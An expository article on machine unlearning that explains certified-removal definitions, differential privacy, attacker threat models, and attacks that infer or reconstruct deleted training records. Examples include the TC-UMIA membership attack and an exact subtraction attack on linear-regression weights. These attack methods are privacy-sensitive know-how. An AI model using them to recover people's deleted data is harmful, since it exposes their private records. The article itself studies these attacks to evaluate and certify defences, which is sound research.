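# Attacks on machine unlearning and the privacy guarantees needed to certify it

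## What machine unlearning is and what a certificate promises

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training records no longer influence it, without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Privacy law motivated most of the early work, because a person may ask a company to erase data that it has already used to train a model.

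A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm takes a set of records, such as photographs with labels or medical histories with diagnoses, and searches for parameters that keep the model's errors on those records small. The algorithm usually starts from random parameters and visits the records in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The provider is the organisation that trains the model, holds the data and carries out deletion requests. When a request arrives, the records to delete form the forget set and the other training records form the retain set.

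Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them have their personal data erased under certain conditions. California has a comparable law. It is less clear how far such a right extends to models trained on the data. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) note this ambiguity in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. They also cite an order in which the US Federal Trade Commission required a company to delete both the data of users who had left and the models it had derived from that data.

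Deleting a row from a database does not change a model that has already trained on that row. Researchers usually demonstrate this with membership inference, which means deciding from a model's outputs or parameters whether a record was in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. The attacker gathers data similar to the provider's and trains a stand-in model on part of it. The stand-in responds differently to the records it trained on than to the rest, so the attacker trains a classifier to recognise the difference and applies it to the real model's outputs. If a clinic for a single disease trained the model on its patients' records, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. A reconstruction attack recovers the content of the record as well.

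### Retraining as the standard of comparison

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch on the retain set. Nothing in the new model can come from the forget set, because the training algorithm never uses it. But Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) note in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that a modern deep-learning model may take several weeks to train and cost millions of dollars, and deletion requests can arrive at any time.

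Exact unlearning produces models with the same probability distribution as retrained ones, but with less computation. Sekhari and colleagues give a simple case in which the "model" is the average of n numbers, and the provider stores only that average. To delete m of the numbers, the provider multiplies the average by n, subtracts the m numbers and divides by n − m. This gives exactly the average that retraining would give, without using the retain set. For larger models, the best-known scheme splits the training records into shards, trains one model per shard and combines their predictions, so deleting a record requires retraining only on its shard. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, judge exact unlearning largely impractical at scale because existing schemes either work only for simple models or lose some model quality through sharding.

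In approximate unlearning, the provider adjusts the trained model's parameters so that the distribution of the resulting model is close to that of retrained models. Some approximate methods are supported only by experiments. Certified unlearning methods come with a proof of how close the two distributions are.

Retraining on the retain set removes less than the word "forget" suggests. A model that never saw one particular photograph of a cat will probably still recognise it as a cat, because it learned from other cats. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of specific records, and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set contains only examples. The distinction is useful, but the established definitions, and the certificates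 built on them, still use "unlearning" for the removal of specific records.

The phrase "adversarial machine unlearning" also has several meanings. In one, the adversary is a person who exploits the deletion process. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies deletion requests designed to ruin a model's accuracy, and the survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) catalogues attacks of this sort. In another, the adversary is a tool of the provider. Di and colleagues set up a game in which the unlearner picks new parameters, knowing that an auditor will respond with the best membership-inference attack it can train. The unlearner minimises the model's loss on the retain set plus a constant times the auditor's success. In *AMUN* (2025), "adversarial" refers to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make a model misclassify them.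 The method finds one near each record in the forget set and trains the model a little further on these examples, which lowers its confidence on the records themselves.

### The definition of certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition on which much of the later work rests. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training set, x the record to delete and M the removal mechanism, which receives the trained model, the data and x. Let W be any set of possible models. Then M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every D, every x in D and every W,

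Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ W] + δ, and

Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ W] + δ.

For any property a model might have, the probability that the unlearned model has it must be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with the two models exchanged. Two random outputs that satisfy both inequalities are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Retraining itself satisfies them with ε and δ both zero. Guo and colleagues' own algorithm, for linear models, satisfies them by approximately correcting the parameters and masking the remaining error with noise.

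The allowance δ has to be tiny for the certificate to offer much protection. A mechanism can satisfy the definition with ε = 0 even if it publishes the deleted record alongside the model with probability δ, as long as it retrains correctly the rest of the time. A δ of one in a hundred would therefore permit full disclosure in one deletion out of a hundred.

The guarantee is stated in terms of probabilities because unlearned parameters can lie near the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted record. Guo and colleagues show this with a small linear model. Each training record has one input feature that no other record uses, and training leaves a weight at exactly zero unless some record makes it non-zero. Suppose an approximate method deletes record i by shrinking its weight to 0.0001. The distance between this model and the retrained one is tiny, but anyone who reads the parameters can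 be certain that record i was in the training data, because no other record could have made that weight non-zero.

Sekhari and colleagues changed the definition in ways that matter for what a provider has to do. In the same letters, with F for a forget set of up to m records and T(D) for statistics that the provider keeps about the data, they require

Pr[M(F, A(D), T(D)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(∅, A(D∖F), T(D∖F)) ∈ W] + δ,

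together with the reverse inequality. The forget set may hold many records instead of one. The unlearner works from the stored statistics and need not have the training data at hand. And the reference on the right is no longer the retrained model as it comes out of training, but that model after the unlearner has processed it with an empty request.

This last change means the training algorithm no longer has to be random. Under the older definition, a deterministic A and a slightly inaccurate M would produce two distinct fixed models, which cannot satisfy the inequality for any finite ε unless δ is 1. The provider therefore has to add noise during training even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Under Sekhari and colleagues' definition, only the unlearner needs to add noise. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) adopted this definition partly for that reason in *A Certified Unlearning Approach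 without Access to Source Data*. However, a provider who publishes A(D) unchanged, and runs M only when a request comes in, has published a model that appears on neither side of the inequality. The noise in the next model may then reveal that somebody asked for a deletion. The inequality also constrains only the model that M returns. The statistics T(D) are secret state, data-dependent information that the provider keeps between deletions and does not publish, and the definition puts no limit on what they contain.

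Sarmasarkar and colleagues use an even looser definition, in which the unlearned model may resemble the output of any reference algorithm that uses only the retain set. The main guarantee still holds, because such an algorithm has no access to the deleted data and so cannot reveal it.

### What a value of epsilon allows an attacker

An ε of 1 or 5 means little on its face. It becomes concrete as a limit on a statistical test. Suppose an attacker holds a published model and wants to know whether the provider trained on record x and then deleted it, or never had x at all. Let W be the set of models for which the attacker answers "deleted". The false-positive rate is the probability that a model which never saw x falls in W, and the true-positive rate is the probability that the unlearned model does. With δ = 0, the first inequality of the definition gives

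true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

The second inequality, applied to the models outside W, gives

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate).

Both must hold, so the smaller number is the limit. For an attacker who accepts 5% false positives the limits are as follows.

| ε | Limit from the first inequality | Limit from the second | Highest possible true-positive rate |
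|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 42.4% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 65.1% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 87.1% | 36.9% |
| 3 | none (above 100%) | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | none (above 100%) | 99.4% | 99.4% |

An attacker who ignores the model and answers "deleted" at random one time in twenty gets a true-positive rate of 5%. At ε = 0.5, the best possible attack does only slightly better. At ε = 5, the certificate allows an attack that is right almost every time, so a provider who advertises it promises almost nothing. These are upper bounds, and an actual attack may fall far below them.

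The ceilings hold for every training set, every record and every test, including future ones, which no experiment can establish. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) defines membership inference on an unlearned model as a game in which a challenger trains a model, unlearns some of the records and gives the adversary a record and a model to judge. The challenger picks the data, and the aim is to measure leakage on realistic datasets rather than worst-case ones. An adversary's success in such a game can refute a claimed ε, but its failure doesn't confirm the claim, because another adversary might succeed.

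### Differential privacy as deletion in advance

The two inequalities come from differential privacy, an older guarantee about training rather than deletion. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set W of models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ W] + δ.

Changing one record barely changes the distribution of the result. If D′ is D without x, the inequality, applied in both directions, is the definition of certified removal when M does nothing. The original model is already indistinguishable from one that never saw x, so the provider can fulfil the deletion request without changing the model. Guo and colleagues note that data the algorithm never memorised does not need to be removed.

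This protection weakens as deletion requests accumulate. Comparing D with D minus two records takes two steps, through D minus one record. Each step contributes a factor of e^ε, so the total is e^(2ε). For k records the standard bound is kε, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out. If an algorithm is differentially private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the ceiling in the table is 5.5% for one deleted record. For ten records ε becomes 1 and the ceiling 13.6%, and for fifty ε becomes 5 and the ceiling 99.4%. The allowance δ grows faster than ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that two steps raise it to (1 + e^ε)δ.

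The provider could aim for a smaller ε from the start, but that requires more noise and yields a worse model. Sekhari and colleagues quantified this trade-off with deletion capacity, the largest number of records a provider can delete while the expected error on unseen data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable. For convex losses (roughly, training problems with no false minima), with n training records and d parameters, algorithms that rely on differential privacy alone reach a capacity of about n/√d. An unlearning algorithm that takes into account which records must be deleted can reach about n/d^(1/4). With a million records and ten thousand parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, these capacities are 10,000 and 100,000 deletions. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) uses the same definition of unlearning and also measures deletion capacity.

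Differential privacy is not necessary for deletion either. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Because the model contains the records themselves, it is not differentially private, but the provider can remove a record perfectly by deleting it from the stored set.

### Why accuracy cannot certify deletion

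Accuracy alone cannot show that the deletion worked, even if the unlearned model does as well as a retrained one on the retain set, on fresh data and on the forget set.

A model can match the accuracy of a retrained model and still contain the record it was supposed to unlearn. For example, suppose a model has a million parameters, each stored to seven significant digits. A record of 1,000 characters, encoded as three digits per character, can be written over the last digits of 3,000 parameters. This changes each of them by at most about one part in a hundred thousand, which is far too little to alter more than a stray prediction in an ordinary classifier. If the provider then unlearns the record by bringing the leading digits into line with a retrained model but leaves the last digits alone, every accuracy figure will match retraining. The whole record will still be in the model, and anyone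 who knows which digits to read can recover it.

Certified removal rules this out. Let W be the set of models whose last digits, in those 3,000 places, encode the record. The unlearned model falls in W with probability 1. If the last digits of a retrained model are effectively random, it falls in W with probability 10^(−3000). Unless δ is close to 1, the first inequality then requires ε to be at least about 6,900, which is too large for any provider to present as a guarantee.

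The argument depends on what the inequality covers. Mercuri and colleagues state their version for the model's prediction on each individual input, not for its parameters. If the predictions are class labels and the hidden digits never change a label, a model that still contains the record would satisfy that version. When the provider publishes the parameters, the guarantee has to cover them. Such a guarantee also covers the predictions, because anything computed from a model alone obeys the same bound as the model.

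Accuracy on the forget set is a misleading measure of unlearning even when nobody is hiding anything. Di and colleagues observe that some records are easy and others hard whether or not the model trained on them, so high accuracy on deleted records may only mean that those records are easy. Lowering that accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If a retrained model would classify a deleted photograph correctly and the unlearned model doesn't, the error reveals that the photograph was deleted, which the second inequality of the definition is meant to prevent. In experiments, models that had not unlearned have also passed accuracy-based tests.

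### What the certificate does not cover

The definition does not require unlearning to be fast. Retraining from scratch at every request satisfies it perfectly but saves no computation. *Poisoning Attacks on Certified Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that theoretical work had proved indistinguishability but largely left out how much computation unlearning takes. A guarantee that doesn't limit computation gives no protection against an attacker who tries to increase it. Separate definitions cover efficiency, including one reported by Mercuri and colleagues under which an unlearning algorithm is "strong" if the time per deletion grows at most logarithmically with the number of deletions.

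Model quality also needs a separate definition. An unlearner that discards all the data and always returns the same blank model satisfies Sekhari and colleagues' inequality with ε = δ = 0. Even matching retraining perfectly doesn't ensure quality, because retraining on the remaining data may itself give a poor model. Suppose the provider has recorded 100 tosses of a fair coin, 50 heads and 50 tails, and estimates the chance of heads by the average, 0.5. Twenty people whose tosses came up heads ask for deletion. Exact unlearning then returns 30/80, or 0.375, which is far from the true 0.5. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, once deletions exceed a fixed fraction of the data, badly chosen requests spoil the model under any unlearner, even one with access to the whole retain set.

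The inequalities compare the unlearned model with a retrained one and do not involve the model that the provider published before the deletion. In the averaging example, anyone who saved the old average of n numbers and then sees the new average of n − 1 can multiply each average by its count and subtract. The difference is the deleted number, even though the deletion was exact, with ε = 0.

The certificate does not protect people who did not ask for deletion. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, deletes records perfectly but stores every remaining record unaltered. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore extends the membership game from two possible answers to three, to look for leakage beyond the forget set. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that a deletion mechanism should both bound what an observer can recover about deleted records and guarantee differential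 privacy for the records still in the database.

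## What an attacker can see, submit and know

Published attacks on machine unlearning differ in what the attacker wants, how they can take part in the deletion process, and how much they know about the provider's algorithms. Papers often combine the last two under the term "black-box access", which means the attacker can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot inspect its parameters. The term does not specify whether the attacker knows how the provider trained the model. *CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence against reconstruction attacks, describes a black-box attacker who knows both the learning and unlearning algorithms and can run them on their own data. The attacker in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* has the same access to the model but knows neither algorithm.

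An attacker may want to lower the model's accuracy in general, cause particular wrong predictions, raise the provider's computing costs or obtain private information. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* uses roughly this list, but it defines the privacy goal as learning about records that somebody has asked to delete, which leaves out attackers who want the records that nobody asked to delete.

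Process access is the ability to contribute records, request deletions or observe the models that result. One person often has all three, since privacy law gives people who contribute data a right to request its deletion. An attacker who can only observe has to wait for other people's requests, while one who can contribute records and request their deletion can plan a deletion before the provider trains the model.

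An attacker may also know some parts of the system and not others. A provider that offers its model for download reveals the parameters and the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) but may keep the training and unlearning algorithms secret. Another attacker may know both algorithms in full but have no access to the parameters. Knowing the model or the algorithms does not imply knowing the data. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the algorithms and can read whatever the provider still stores after a deletion. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker needs to know only which task the provider's algorithm solves.

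The table compares these four threat models with those used in Sekhari and colleagues' certificate and in *Forget Unlearning*. The entries for those two come from Lu and colleagues' account.

| Threat model | Goal | Process access | Knowledge of the algorithms | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* | Tell whether a record was deleted, remains or was never used | Queries the models before and after a deletion | None | Similar data; no architecture or parameters |
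| Wang and colleagues | Infer private content of deleted records | Queries the models before and after a deletion | Learning and unlearning | Data from the same distribution; no parameters |
| Cohen and colleagues | Reconstruct remaining records | Contributes records, deletes them one by one, sees every result | None needed | The task |
| *Forget Unlearning* | Learn about a deleted record | Makes adaptive requests | Not the unlearning algorithm | Every remaining record |
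| Sekhari and colleagues | Tell an unlearned model from the reference model | Sees the model after the deletion | Learning and unlearning | Every remaining record |
| Lu and colleagues | Learn about deleted records | Sees the model and all stored data after the deletion | Learning and unlearning | Only the remaining records that the provider stores |

An attacker who knows less is not always weaker. The attacker in the first row knows far less than the one in Sekhari and colleagues' threat model, but also sees the model from before the deletion, and the certificate does not cover that access.

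### What process access can replace

An attacker who does not know the learning algorithm can still submit the same input before and after a deletion and compare the outputs. This takes two queries per record, but the first must come before the provider replaces the model. The attacker must therefore guess which records will matter, or hope that the provider keeps the old version online. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* points to two commercial platforms, DataRobot and H2O.ai, that support several versions of a model.

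Comparing two models is harder if the attacker doesn't know what the provider changed between them. Attackers who delete their own records know at least part of the change, but they must place those records in the training set beforehand and can delete each one only once. How much they learn depends on the task. If the provider publishes an exact sum, attackers learn nothing by deleting their own number, because they could have subtracted it themselves. Cohen and colleagues prove that for other tasks, a few such deletions can expose almost the whole dataset, whatever algorithm the provider uses.

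An attacker who lacks the algorithm can use a stand-in model, as in ordinary membership inference, but must also unlearn some of the stand-in's records and observe how its outputs change. This requires a suitable dataset, at least one full training run and one unlearning run. It also introduces error, since the stand-in may react to a deletion differently from the provider's model.

Some attacks need a gradient, which gives the rate at which a model's output changes as each number in the input changes. An attacker who can read the parameters computes it directly. With queries alone, the attacker can estimate it by nudging one number at a time. For a model f, an input x and a small step h, the estimate for the i-th number is

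(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries. At 224 by 224 pixels it takes 150,529. An attack that adjusts a small image over a hundred steps would need more than 300,000 queries, which a provider could notice or charge for. Nudging the image in a few random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. If the provider rounds its outputs, small differences disappear, and if it returns only the predicted label, most nudges change nothing at all. The estimate also covers only changes to the input. For the effect of a change in the parameters, the attacker has to fall back on a stand-in. Query-based estimates can also help an attacker to craft deletion requests that damage the model.

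### An attack that uses neither algorithm

The attacker in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* has much the same access as a customer of an online prediction service. They can query the model before and after a deletion and see the probability each version assigns to every label. They do not know the architecture, the unlearning method or the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). They cannot contribute records or influence which ones the provider deletes. They have a shadow dataset, a collection of labelled records that may come from a different distribution than the provider's.

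The TC-UMIA attack tries to classify a given record as deleted, remaining or never used.

1. The attacker trains a stand-in model on part of the shadow dataset.
2. They unlearn a random 2% of its training records with any available method, which gives a second stand-in.
3. They query both stand-ins on equal numbers of deleted, remaining and unused records, and note the probability that each model gives to the correct label. They repeat this for five random selections.
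4. They train a small neural network to predict the class from those two probabilities, and then apply it to the provider's two models.

Training usually raises the probability of the correct label. A remaining record therefore tends to score high on both models, an unused record low on both, and a deleted record high before the deletion and lower afterwards. The drop separates deleted records from the others, and the sum of the two probabilities separates remaining records from unused ones. The paper tests the attack with the two probabilities and with their difference and sum. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so similar results are expected, and they differ by at most 1.72 percentage points.

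The experiments cover three image classifiers, four image collections and a small language model, Pythia-70m, on two text collections. For the image classifiers, the provider unlearns by full retraining, by the sharding scheme from the previous section or by one of three approximate methods. Two other attacks serve as baselines. The two-round attack runs ordinary membership inference on each model separately and combines the results. U-Leak, a 2021 attack by Chen and colleagues, trains a classifier on the outputs of both models. It originally distinguished only between deleted and unused records, so the experiments use a version retrained for three classes.

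The next table gives results for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, when the provider unlearns by retraining. The attack columns show the share of records sorted correctly. Random guessing would reach 33.3%.

| Image collection | Model's accuracy on remaining images | Model's accuracy on new images | TC-UMIA | U-Leak | Two-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 97.8% | 61.9% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 44.2% |
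| CIFAR-100 | 98.2% | 31.1% | 80.0% | 62.1% | 57.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.98% | 12.7% | 92.5% | 86.4% | 83.3% |

TC-UMIA works best on heavily overfitted models. The TinyImageNet classifier has memorised its training images and gets seven out of eight new ones wrong, so a confident correct answer almost reveals that an image was in the training set. On models with little overfitting both before and after the deletion, the attack classified only 37.5% of CIFAR-10 records and 41.2% of CINIC-10 records correctly. Its highest figures are therefore a poor guide to its performance on a model that generalises well. On the language model, after retraining, the attack reached 73.7% on a collection of film-review sentences, compared with 62.0% for U-Leak and 46.2% for the two-round attack. That model was also heavily overfitted, with 99.2% accuracy on its remaining records and 46.3% on new ones.

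At a false-positive rate of 5% in the CIFAR-100 test, TC-UMIA identified 69.0% of the deleted records and 44.3% of the remaining ones. Retraining satisfies the certificate with ε = 0, which limits an attacker who sees only the new model to a true-positive rate of 5%. TC-UMIA can exceed that limit because it compares the new model with the old one. The test used equal numbers of deleted, remaining and unused records. If only one candidate in a hundred had been deleted, the same rates would make about seven out of eight "deleted" verdicts wrong. The attack is better at detecting the deletion of unusual records. Its score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.4% when the deleted CIFAR-10 images were outliers created by adding heavy noise, against 46.1% for ordinary images.

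The paper also argues that unlearning makes the remaining records easier to identify. An existing membership attack recognised 80.3% of remaining CIFAR-10 records as members before retraining, and either 90.9% or 92.9% afterwards, as two of the paper's tables disagree. These percentages leave out false positives, so part of the increase could come from the attack labelling more records as members, whether or not they are. The gap in the model's accuracy between remaining and unused records grew only from 24.2 to 26.4 points. There is firmer evidence that comparing the original and unlearned models helps an attacker. TC-UMIA, which uses both, recognised up to 12.5 points more of the remaining records than the older attack did on the unlearned model alone. The paper's larger figure of 22.7 comes from a comparison with the older attack on the original model.

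Using the wrong architecture for the stand-in lowered the score by at most 4.04 points, training it on a different image collection by at most 1.54, and unlearning with a different method by at most 7.65. These experiments support the claim that an attacker's ignorance of the provider's methods is a weak defence, but they don't fully test it. Each test changed only one of the three, while the attacker in the threat model knows none of them, and the combined loss could be larger than any of the separate ones. The paper's main results also appear to come from stand-ins that match the provider's model.

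Restricting the outputs weakens the attack somewhat. On a small classifier trained on CINIC-10, TC-UMIA's score fell from 77.2% to 65.7% when the provider rounded the probabilities. When the provider returned only the predicted label, the score was 69.2% in one test and 62.5% in another. Training with differential privacy at ε = 5 reduced the score to 35.1%, close to guessing, but also reduced the classifier's accuracy on new images from 55.6% to 46.8%.

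### Why a certificate should allow for an attacker who knows the algorithm

A failed attack by someone who doesn't know the algorithm is weak evidence of safety, because attackers can learn more over time. Wang and colleagues justify assuming a well-informed attacker by pointing to existing techniques for stealing a model's hyperparameters through queries. Attackers can also learn about the algorithm from employees who change jobs or from papers that companies publish about their methods. A certificate that depended on secrecy could therefore fail even if the model stayed the same.

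The (ε, δ) inequalities hold for every set W of models, so the attacker may choose W after studying the source code of both algorithms, all the remaining records and the record whose presence is in question. The attacker must not know the algorithms' random draws, because the probabilities in the inequalities come from those draws.

Suppose a provider publishes the average salary of a group plus random noise. An attacker who knows the formula and the distribution of the noise still cannot tell how much of the published number is noise, but one who also has the seed of the random-number generator can recompute the noise and subtract it to get the exact average. The provider therefore has to keep the seed secret, and can replace it at every deletion, but the algorithm can be public. Ciphers follow the same principle, with a public method and a secret key.

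According to Lu and colleagues, the definition in *Forget Unlearning* assumes an attacker who doesn't know the unlearning algorithm. The definition compares the unlearned model with the output of some random procedure that never receives the deleted record and need not be the provider's own algorithm. An attacker who knows the real algorithm might notice that the published model doesn't look like a retrained one and conclude that a deletion took place. But knowing the algorithm reveals almost nothing more about the record's content. As Cohen and colleagues state the definition, the same procedure has to work for every possible deleted record, so two different records must leave behind nearly the same distribution of models.

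### System-aware unlearning

Lu and colleagues argue that the standard definition is too strict because it protects against an attacker they consider unrealistic, one who knows every remaining record and can rerun the algorithm on them. Their example is a provider that draws a random sample of m records, trains on it and discards everything else. When someone in the sample asks for deletion, the provider retrains on the other m − 1, so neither the new model nor the stored sample contains the deleted record. This procedure still fails the standard definition, because retraining from scratch would draw a new sample of m records, and a model trained on m records has a different distribution from one trained on m − 1.

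Their alternative, system-aware unlearning, compares everything the provider holds after the deletion. Let I(D, F) be the state of the system after the provider has trained on D and deleted F, including the model, any stored records and any statistics. The algorithm satisfies the definition if every training set D has a subset C, fixed before the requests arrive, such that for every forget set F and every set W of states,

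Pr[I(D, F) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(C∖F, ∅) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In other words, the system must look as though the provider had started with only the records in C and had never received those in F.

This definition is stricter than Sekhari and colleagues' because it covers secret state, but looser because the provider may use training on C∖F, instead of D∖F, as the reference. Both definitions leave out the model that the provider published before the deletion. Lu and colleagues also require that deletion requests not depend on the algorithm's random draws.

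Under the looser reference, if the model and the stored data depend only on C, the provider can fulfil a request for any record outside C by doing nothing. Lu and colleagues apply this to linear classification, where the model assigns one of two labels according to the sign of a weighted sum. They cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2025) that, under the standard definition, exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires storing the whole dataset. Their own algorithm goes through the records in order and keeps only those that add something new to the ones already kept. In a test with 249,215 shopping records and 80,000 deletions, it stored 13.1% of the data and took 58.3 seconds to process the deletions. Exact retraining took 579.3 seconds and the sharding scheme took 1,174.3, and both stored all the data. The algorithm's accuracy was comparable to that of exact retraining.

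To show that the comparison with C∖F is safe, Lu and colleagues offer a theorem that C∖F never carries more information about F than D∖F does. The proof splits D∖F into the remaining records inside C and those outside it, and treats the two parts together as equivalent to D∖F. But the split also shows which remaining records the provider chose to keep, and that choice can depend on the deleted records.

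Their own algorithm provides a counterexample. It keeps a record with input x if xᵀA⁻¹x exceeds a fixed threshold. The matrix A starts as λ times the identity matrix, and the algorithm adds xxᵀ to it for each record it keeps. Let λ be 1 and the threshold 0.1. Suppose Alice contributes a record whose input is a unit vector, an attacker then contributes nine records with the same input, and all other inputs are perpendicular to it. Once the provider has kept n of these ten records, xᵀA⁻¹x for the next one is 1/(1 + n). The provider therefore keeps Alice's record and the attacker's first eight, and skips the attacker's last.

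Alice asks for deletion, which leaves eight records. If she had never contributed, the provider would have kept all nine of the attacker's records. With every label equal to +1, the model's weight in this direction is 8/9 after the deletion, but would have been 9/10 without her contribution. An attacker who reads the parameters can therefore tell with certainty that somebody else's record had been stored. Yet the algorithm satisfies the system-aware definition with ε = δ = 0, because training on the remaining stored records alone would produce exactly the same state. The standard definition does not allow this, because it compares the result with the model that would exist if Alice had never contributed, which has weight 9/10.

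Lu and colleagues write that an attacker could never have known about a record the provider skipped. That is a reasonable assumption about an outsider, but not about someone who submitted the record. Their definition therefore fits a provider that gathers its own data better than a service that trains on data its users submit. A provider that relies on this definition would have to show that attackers cannot contribute records and do not otherwise know what the provider discarded.

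The definition also doesn't protect people who never asked for deletion. The reconstruction attack of Cohen and colleagues applies to every definition that perfect retraining satisfies. Perfect retraining satisfies the system-aware definition too, if C is the whole training set and the provider stores only the model and the remaining records. So a system-aware certificate, like the standard one, can cover a provider even when an attacker can reconstruct the remaining records from its successive models.

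## Recovering deleted records by comparing two models

Deleting a record can expose it, because an attacker can compare two results that differ only by that record. When the provider publishes a sum, one subtraction is enough, as with the average of n numbers earlier. For example, a firm's published salary total falls from 25,000,000 to 24,938,000 euros after one of its 500 employees has her record deleted. The old total alone didn't reveal her salary because it also included 499 others, but anyone who kept that total can now work out that she earned 62,000 euros. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that deletion can harm the privacy of the person whose data it removes.

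### Linear regression

A linear regression predicts a number, such as a person's income, as a weighted sum of the features in their record. Training chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. These weights depend on the data only through certain sums over the records, so a similar subtraction works. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker who can read the weights before and after one deletion can recover the deleted record almost exactly. The attacker has some public records from the same population but no access to the training set. The provider deletes the record by fully retraining the model without it, so the attack does not depend on the record having any leftover influence on the new model.

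Let x be the deleted record's features and y the true value that the model should have predicted for it. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the features of the retained records, v the list of their true values, and A = XᵀX. The weights are β⁺ before the deletion and β⁻ after it. Minimising the squared errors requires

Aβ⁻ = Xᵀv, and

(A + xxᵀ)β⁺ = Xᵀv + xy.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

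A(β⁺ − β⁻) = x(y − xᵀβ⁺).

The bracket on the right is the record's residual r, its true value minus the original model's prediction. If A has an inverse, the change in the weights is therefore

β⁻ − β⁺ = −A⁻¹xr.

Because r is a single number, multiplying this change by A gives a multiple of x. Most regressions include a constant feature that equals 1 in every record, so the attacker can recover x by dividing this multiple by its entry for that feature.

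For example, suppose A is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 50. The deleted record is (1, 3), where the first feature is the constant 1, and its residual is 2. The deletion changes the weights by −(1 × 2/100, 3 × 2/50) = (−0.02, −0.12). Multiplying this change by A gives (−2, −6), and dividing by the first entry, −2, gives the record (1, 3). An attacker who knows A exactly also learns that the residual was 2, and can add it to the old model's prediction to get y.

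In practice the attacker estimates A from the public records. An error in its overall scale doesn't change the recovered features. With a tenth as many public records, the estimate might be 10 and 5, which gives (−0.2, −0.6) and, after rescaling, (1, 3) again. An error in the proportions does change them, so an estimate of 100 and 55 would give (1, 3.3). If the original model predicted the record perfectly, r is zero, the weights don't change and the attacker learns nothing.

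Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on 2018 income data from the American Community Survey for three US states. By comparing the two models, it reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. The regressions explained only 28% to 35% of the variation in income, so most records had sizeable residuals. With only the original model, a leading membership inference attack that used 64 stand-in models did little better than guessing who was in the data.

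### Noise and batching

A provider can hide the change by adding random noise to the new weights. In the example, if the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplying by A increases the standard deviations to 10 and 5, which obscures (−2, −6). If the standard deviation were 0.01, multiplying by A would increase it to only 1 and 0.5, and the attacker could still roughly recover the record.

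However, adding noise only to the new model gives no privacy guarantee, because an attacker who knows the retained records can independently compute the noiseless new weights and compare them with the old ones. The unlearning certificate also doesn't require enough noise to protect the deleted records. A certified unlearner adds noise to cover the gap between its result and retraining, so if it retrains perfectly, the certificate requires no noise at all.

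Differentially private training adds noise scaled to the record's whole influence on the original model. If the original model is trained this way and the provider then retrains without the record, using fresh randomness, the new model does not depend on the record, so the two models together reveal no more about the deleted record's content than the original did alone.

The provider can also process several deletions at once. The attacker then recovers a sum of the deleted records, each multiplied by its residual. Suppose the batch also contains the record (1, 5), with a residual of 1, and A is as before. The attacker obtains (−3, −11), which scales to (1, 3.67) and matches neither record. But if the attacker contributed the second record, they know its features and true value, so they can compute its residual from the old model, subtract its share and recover (1, 3). This requires A at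 the right scale, so the attacker must know roughly how many records the provider holds. A batch therefore protects people only if it contains enough requests from others who are not working with the attacker.

### From regressions to neural networks

The attack extends to any model that applies a linear regression to the output of a fixed, known function. A common example is a large pre-trained network whose last layer the provider has trained on its own data. The attacker first recovers the function's output for the deleted record, then searches for an input that produces it.

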